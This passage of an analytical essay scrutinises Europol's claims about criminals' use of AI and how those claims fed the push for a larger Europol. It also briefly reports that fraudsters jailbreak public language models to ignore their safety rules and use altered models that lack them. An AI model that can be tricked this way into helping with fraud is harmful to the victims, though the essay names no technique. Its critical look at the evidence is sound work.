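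Reuters concentrated on fraud. Its report opens by saying that gangs use AI-powered scams to expand faster and more cheaply, in many languages, and are harder to detect. MCAC, an intelligence centre in the US state of Maryland, reposted the report as *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*. The opening is a fair summary of what Europol wrote, but it is all in the present tense. Help Net Security's *How AI, corruption and digital tools fuel Europe's criminal underworld* likewise says that AI helps criminals work "faster, smarter, and at greater scale", without indicating that much of the SOCTA's material on AI is forecast. Europol's own summaries had already blurred the distinction between current use and forecasts, so journalists who relied on them would have had trouble noticing it.

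News coverage reported the most speculative claim, about criminal networks run entirely by AI, more accurately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of "Shadow Alliance" Between States and Criminals* (2025) kept Europol's "could", as did Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold*, despite its unhedged headline.

The "tenfold" figure has no basis in the SOCTA. Europol's general page on AI has no numbers, and the figure doesn't appear in the body of Agence Europe's article either. The article is a translation from French, so "tenfold" most likely comes from the verb *décupler*, which literally means to multiply by ten but is also used for any large increase.

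None of these articles quotes anyone who doubts the AI claim. The only outside commentator is an executive at AppSOC, a company that sells security products. He told Infosecurity Magazine that AI "exponentially" expands the reach and credibility of scams, but offered no figures.

### The case for a larger Europol

Officials used the launch to ask for more resources and powers. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, said the EU aimed to provide enough money to double Europol's staff, Corder reports. De Bolle again called for new laws to give police better access to data, according to Agence Europe.

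Two weeks later, on 1 April 2025, the European Commission published *ProtectEU* (2025), a strategy for the EU's internal security. Its first footnote links to the SOCTA, which the Commission lists among the assessments that will inform a wider EU threat analysis. The strategy also promised to turn Europol into "a truly operational police agency". The SOCTA gave the Commission fresh support for this plan but can't have been its origin, since Brunner was already talking about doubling Europol's staff on the day the SOCTA came out.

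The Commission proposed the new law on 24 June 2026. *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has floated doubling Europol's staff and earmarked about €3 billion for the agency over the next budget period. Europol would give more support to joint investigations, work more closely with companies and non-EU countries, and have wider access to data. The Commission also promises stronger oversight.

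Calling Europol a "police force" overstates the change. In the papers attached to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), the Commission says that Europol would get no coercive powers and that member states would stay responsible for investigations. It mainly argues that criminal networks cross borders while each country sees only part of what they do. Europol can combine information from several countries and find links that none of them would notice alone. It can also build expensive technology once, so that each country doesn't have to build its own. Most of this argument doesn't depend on criminals using AI.

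According to Stanciuc, rights groups object that the Commission has planned the surveillance before the safeguards. Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure* makes a related complaint that, since 2019, officials have set up working groups and hubs to bring AI into police and border work, largely without democratic scrutiny. Europol hosts one of them, the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, which started an AI group in spring 2024. Statewatch had to file access-to-documents requests to learn much of this.

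These objections concern power and oversight. They don't dispute that criminals use AI or that AI has accelerated crime.

Europol also has a conflict of interest, because it assesses how serious the threat is and stands to gain staff and powers if politicians find the assessment alarming. Its reports mix assessment with advocacy. Europol writes in the introduction to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), that year's IOCTA, that police "must advocate for regulatory frameworks" to deal with encrypted messaging and must adopt AI themselves. Two days after the Commission proposed the new law, Europol published a report on criminal networks, which Hess (2026) covered for Euronews in *New Europol report delves into EU's most threatening criminal networks*. Brunner, quoted in the report's opening pages, praised the report and then promoted the new mandate, arguing that "solutions can only be European".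 The European Commission (2026) also promoted the stronger mandate in its press release about the report.

The Commission reports that it consulted widely, including with civil society and companies, and found broad agreement that Europol needs better ways to process and analyse information. But the first round of talks, from April to June 2025, was with COSI, Europol's management board and national police chiefs, who were unlikely to ask for a smaller agency. The Commission also reports disagreement over whether to expand Europol's role against hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts by states that fall short of war.

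None of this makes the AI warning wrong. Police may need more staff and better data whether or not they benefit from saying so, and nobody outside law enforcement has Europol's access to case files. But it does mean that Europol's repeated warnings add little without new evidence.

### What criminals have done with AI

In a study published in February 2026, researchers tested how much language models help with fraud and cybercrime over several turns of conversation. They found that the models gave limited help under light prompting, and that safeguards strongly affected how much they helped. This is some reason to doubt that a chatbot can now turn any beginner into a capable cybercriminal.

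The 2026 IOCTA is less reassuring about people who get round the safeguards. It reports that fraudsters often rely on public models that they have "jailbroken", or tricked into ignoring their safety rules. Others use models from the dark web that were built or altered to work without such rules. Criminals can also feed a model malware samples or guides to fraud to improve its output. Europol treats fraudsters' dependence on jailbroken public models as a weakness, presumably because the companies that run them can detect and block the misuse.

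The IOCTA is the better source on how criminals actually use AI, rather than on what AI could do for them. The 2025 edition, *Steal, deal and repeat*, was about the trade in stolen data. Europol put AI in the subtitle of the 2026 edition. That edition came out on 28 April and covers developments in 2025 (Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, 2026), so some of the SOCTA's claims can be compared with what Europol reported a year later.

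| Europol in the 2025 SOCTA | Europol in the 2026 IOCTA | Evidence in the IOCTA |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use deepfakes to pose as company bosses | AI makes CEO fraud and business email compromise more realistic | General statement |
| AI could automate parts of online fraud | Voice chatbots increasingly screen victims before a human takes over | General statement |
| AI could sort stolen data and negotiate ransoms | The ransomware group DragonForce sells analysis of stolen data and scripts for pressuring victims | A named group, but no stated role for AI |
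| AI video tools will probably improve as fast as image tools did | Tools that turn text into video have emerged | General statement |
| Autonomous AI could lead to networks run entirely by AI | Criminals have begun using AI agents "capable of" running whole criminal operations | No case |

The chatbots are the most interesting addition because they show how AI could save labour. Fraudulent call centres waste much of their time on people who hang up or don't believe the story. If software makes the first call, the human callers can focus on people who seem likely to pay. Europol also reports that fraudsters use AI to write code and conversation scripts. These uses are plausible and specific, but Europol doesn't say how many fraud networks have adopted them.

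Europol is inconsistent about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. In the chapter on fraud, it still calls them "a developing driver for crime", but in the closing outlook it says criminals "have already begun" using agents that can conduct entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. These statements could both be true if a few criminals are experimenting. But an agent capable of running a whole fraud may so far have done only part of one, and Europol describes no case in which an agent found the victims, deceived them and collected the money. The claim deserves attention as an early report from an agency with access to investigations, but it is not yet evidence for the AI-controlled networks that Europol imagined in 2025.

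The evidence is strongest for child sexual abuse material, as it was in the SOCTA. Europol says police detect AI-generated material increasingly often. Offenders frequently make it with models that run on their own computers, outside any company's moderation, and train them on real abuse images. In encrypted chat groups, Europol has also found bots that alter existing pictures.

The boxed case about AI in the 2026 IOCTA is the Danish platform already described in the SOCTA. By then, investigators had identified 273 suspects, and the platform's customers came from 29 countries. Europol now calls the platform a "subscription business", whereas in 2025 it described the customers' payments as symbolic. If the newer description is right, the case is closer to organised crime for profit than it first appeared. But police first arrested the administrator in 2024, so the case doesn't show that anything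 changed after the warning.

### Has crime grown because of AI?

Europol says generative AI "continued to accelerate" online fraud in 2025 and calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. It gives no growth rate for fraud and no estimate of AI's share. The agency explains in an appendix that its data are mainly qualitative and come largely from major investigations it supported. Such data can show that a method exists but are poorly suited to measuring how common it is.

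The figures in the 2026 IOCTA don't isolate the effect of AI. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and says attacks rose steadily. It names AI-powered tools for assembling code as one reason new brands can appear so quickly, along with leaked software, rivalry between gangs and police action that breaks up older groups. Reports of financial sexual extortion of children to NCMEC, the US centre that collects them, rose about 70%, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. Europol doesn't attribute this increase to AI.

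Some of the best evidence in the IOCTA concerns SIM boxes, a much more ordinary technology than AI. Each box holds hundreds of phone SIM cards, so criminals can send messages and open accounts in bulk without revealing who they are. In October 2025 police arrested seven people who had run at least 1,200 of these devices with 40,000 cards. Their customers had used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol says that most online fraud now relies on large SIM farms. AI may write the messages, but fraudsters still need a way to deliver them, and cheap SIM cards could explain a good part of the growth in volume.

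Fraud can also still require many people. In 2026 police dismantled a network with several call centres in Albania, where around 450 employees sold fake investments in the victims' own languages, causing at least €50 million in damage. Europol describes the case in its June 2026 report on networks and mentions no use of AI. The investigation took two years, so the network may have developed before the newer tools were available, but it had not replaced its callers with software.

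That report, Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026), does not include in its headline findings a figure for how many networks use AI. It would have been a good place for one, because police in EU countries and partner states supplied data on individual networks. Europol combined these data with its own intelligence to identify the 731 networks that threaten the EU most. The report does give figures for other traits: 85% of the networks use legal businesses, 6% exploit young people and about 5% have some link with terrorism.

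Instead, Europol returns to the general language of the SOCTA, writing that AI "exponentially" increases the scale of criminal operations. A security executive had used the same word in 2025. Europol gives no numbers to support the claim, although claims of exponential growth especially need them.

Europol's list of criminal networks can't show how much AI matters to organised crime. It includes 51 networks in online fraud, two in child sexual exploitation and about 14 (1.9% of the total) in cyber-attacks. Together these make up fewer than one in ten networks, while more than a third specialise in drug trafficking, where the SOCTA did not mention AI. These shares don't mean that AI matters little because, as Europol warns, the number of networks in a crime area doesn't measure the threat. A few online networks have over 100,000 members, and their inclusion is the main reason total membership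 rose from almost 80,000 in 2024 to more than 400,000.

The list also cannot show a trend. Most of the online networks are newly listed, which Europol says may reflect a greater threat, more attention from national police, or both. The total number of networks fell from 821 to 731, but Europol reasonably cautions against reading that as a decline in organised crime, since countries may have changed what they report. The same caution applies equally to the rise in membership, yet Europol's summary presents that rise as a sign of the "scale, reach and increasingly transnational nature of the threat".

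The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review of the risks of AI, found the same gap in the evidence on AI misuse more broadly. Reported incidents are rising, but systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Reports could be rising because there is more crime or because victims and police have learned to recognise AI.

Europol plans to use its findings on networks in an interim SOCTA report in 2027. National police already tell Europol whether a network uses legal businesses or recruits teenagers. Europol could also ask them whether the network uses AI.
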